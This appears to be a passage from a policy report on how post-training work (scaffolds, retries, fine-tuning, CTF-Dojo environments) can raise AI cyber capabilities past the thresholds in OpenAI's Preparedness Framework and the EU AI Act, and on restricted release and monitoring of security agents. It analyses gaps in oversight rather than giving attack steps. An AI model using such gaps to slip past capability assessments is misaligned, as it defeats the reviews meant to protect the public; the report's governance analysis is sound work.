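| Fine-tuning | Part of the test if OpenAI will release the weights; allowing customers to fine-tune can require a new assessment | Further post-training can require an update if it materially changes capabilities |

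Both frameworks therefore count gains made after training. The rules are clearest for changes OpenAI makes itself, such as releasing weights or connecting a model to a new product. If an outsider writes a better scaffold for an unchanged model, OpenAI has to notice the scaffold and decide whether it matters.

The six-month check doesn't fully close this gap. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception is sound only if "capabilities" includes what the model can do in new scaffolds and with larger budgets. OpenAI can also run lighter tests when it suspects that a model's risk has changed.

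Under a footnote in the Preparedness Framework, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model below High ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. The gpt-oss results support this presumption for a model that already works well as an agent. It is riskier for a model just below the threshold, because even a small gain could take the model over it.

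Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside users. These steps bring assessment forward into training, but they don't address what outsiders do with a model after release.

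### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. One objection is that such thresholds miss cheap improvements made later. Eight hours on an H100, the budget with which Wei and colleagues substantially improved a security agent, is a tiny amount by comparison:

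```
8 hours × 3,600 seconds × about 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹
3 × 10¹⁹ / 10²⁵ ≈ 3 millionths
```

Most of that gain came from repeated attempts, which add no training compute. Small specialised models can also stay far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters would need to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it. Yet the privilege-escalation model of that size nearly matched much larger ones on the weaknesses it was trained on.

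This evidence comes from narrow or easy tasks, and neither agent posed a danger comparable to that of a frontier model. It also doesn't show that a frontier model could escape scrutiny, because a model above the compute threshold stays above it whatever scaffold it later runs in. The objection to compute thresholds is strongest if regulators treat compute as a measure of danger, and weaker if they use it only to choose which models to test and then test those models properly.

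One remedy is to extend a developer's duties to modified versions of its models. Wei and colleagues point to SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models fine-tuned within a specified compute limit. They also note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a smaller model that performs unexpectedly well.

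Another argument is that later improvements hardly matter because the next general model will bring a much larger gain. The weak effect of training gpt-oss and the jump to Mythos Preview both support this. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* also supports it, reporting that success rates on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By comparison, CTF-Dojo's training added about 10 points to its best model, although on different challenges.

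OpenAI's 49-point rise may partly reflect better scaffolds and larger budgets. AISI's results also count against the argument, since increasing the token budget 20-fold did more to lengthen the tasks a model could complete than switching to a stronger model did.

The argument also assumes that attackers can use the next general model. If its developer restricts access, attackers may have to use an older open-weight model, and then the gains that matter are those from further training, scaffolds and retries.

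### Defenders and published environments

Most of this work can also help defenders. When an agent reproduces a flaw, the program's maintainers can test their repair with the input that triggered it, which should now be harmless. Companies already pay researchers to find bugs, and reliable verifiers help defenders improve their agents as much as they help attackers.

Defenders using these agents can run their own software in resettable copies and retry as often as they like, while an attacker may get only one attempt at a live service. This advantage largely disappears for widely available software, because attackers can copy it too. Defenders also have to write a fix and get people to install it, but an attacker may need only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

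Zhuo and colleagues intend CTF-Dojo to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities, but acknowledge that others could use it to attack systems and that it lowers "the technical barrier to training powerful cybersecurity agents". They consider the spread of advanced security capabilities "not only possible but imminent". In response, they advocate open research with thoughtful safeguards, and they committed to releasing the code and data pipeline under an open-source licence.

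The case for publishing CTF-Dojo is fairly strong. Its challenges come from pwn.college, a public teaching archive used in 145 countries, so an attacker could already get them. Publication lets other researchers check the results and lets defenders train models to run on their own machines. The trained models also weren't as strong as the dual-use statement suggests. The best one solved about 23 fewer of the 323 test challenges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proprietary model that is now old.

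However, CTF-Dojo's environments may later produce larger gains than the small ones seen so far. A stronger teacher can solve more of the same challenges and produce better training data, and nobody can withdraw environments that others have copied. The case for publication is also weaker for large collections built from recent flaws in real software, especially if they include a verifier that accepts only the intended exploit. Such a collection would save an attacker much more work than an archive of old puzzles.

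Restricted release is easier for a model that stays on its developer's servers. OpenAI writes that advances like Astra's can strengthen defences but also "enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale". Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, but limited access to the most powerful security features. The case for this approach is that vetted defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. The developer can also monitor use, although Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

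Restrictions also shut out some defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair vulnerabilities. Small organisations may find it hardest to get approval, even though they often have few security staff.

The benefit also depends on other developers, because OpenAI expects that attackers may be able to misuse any frontier model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.
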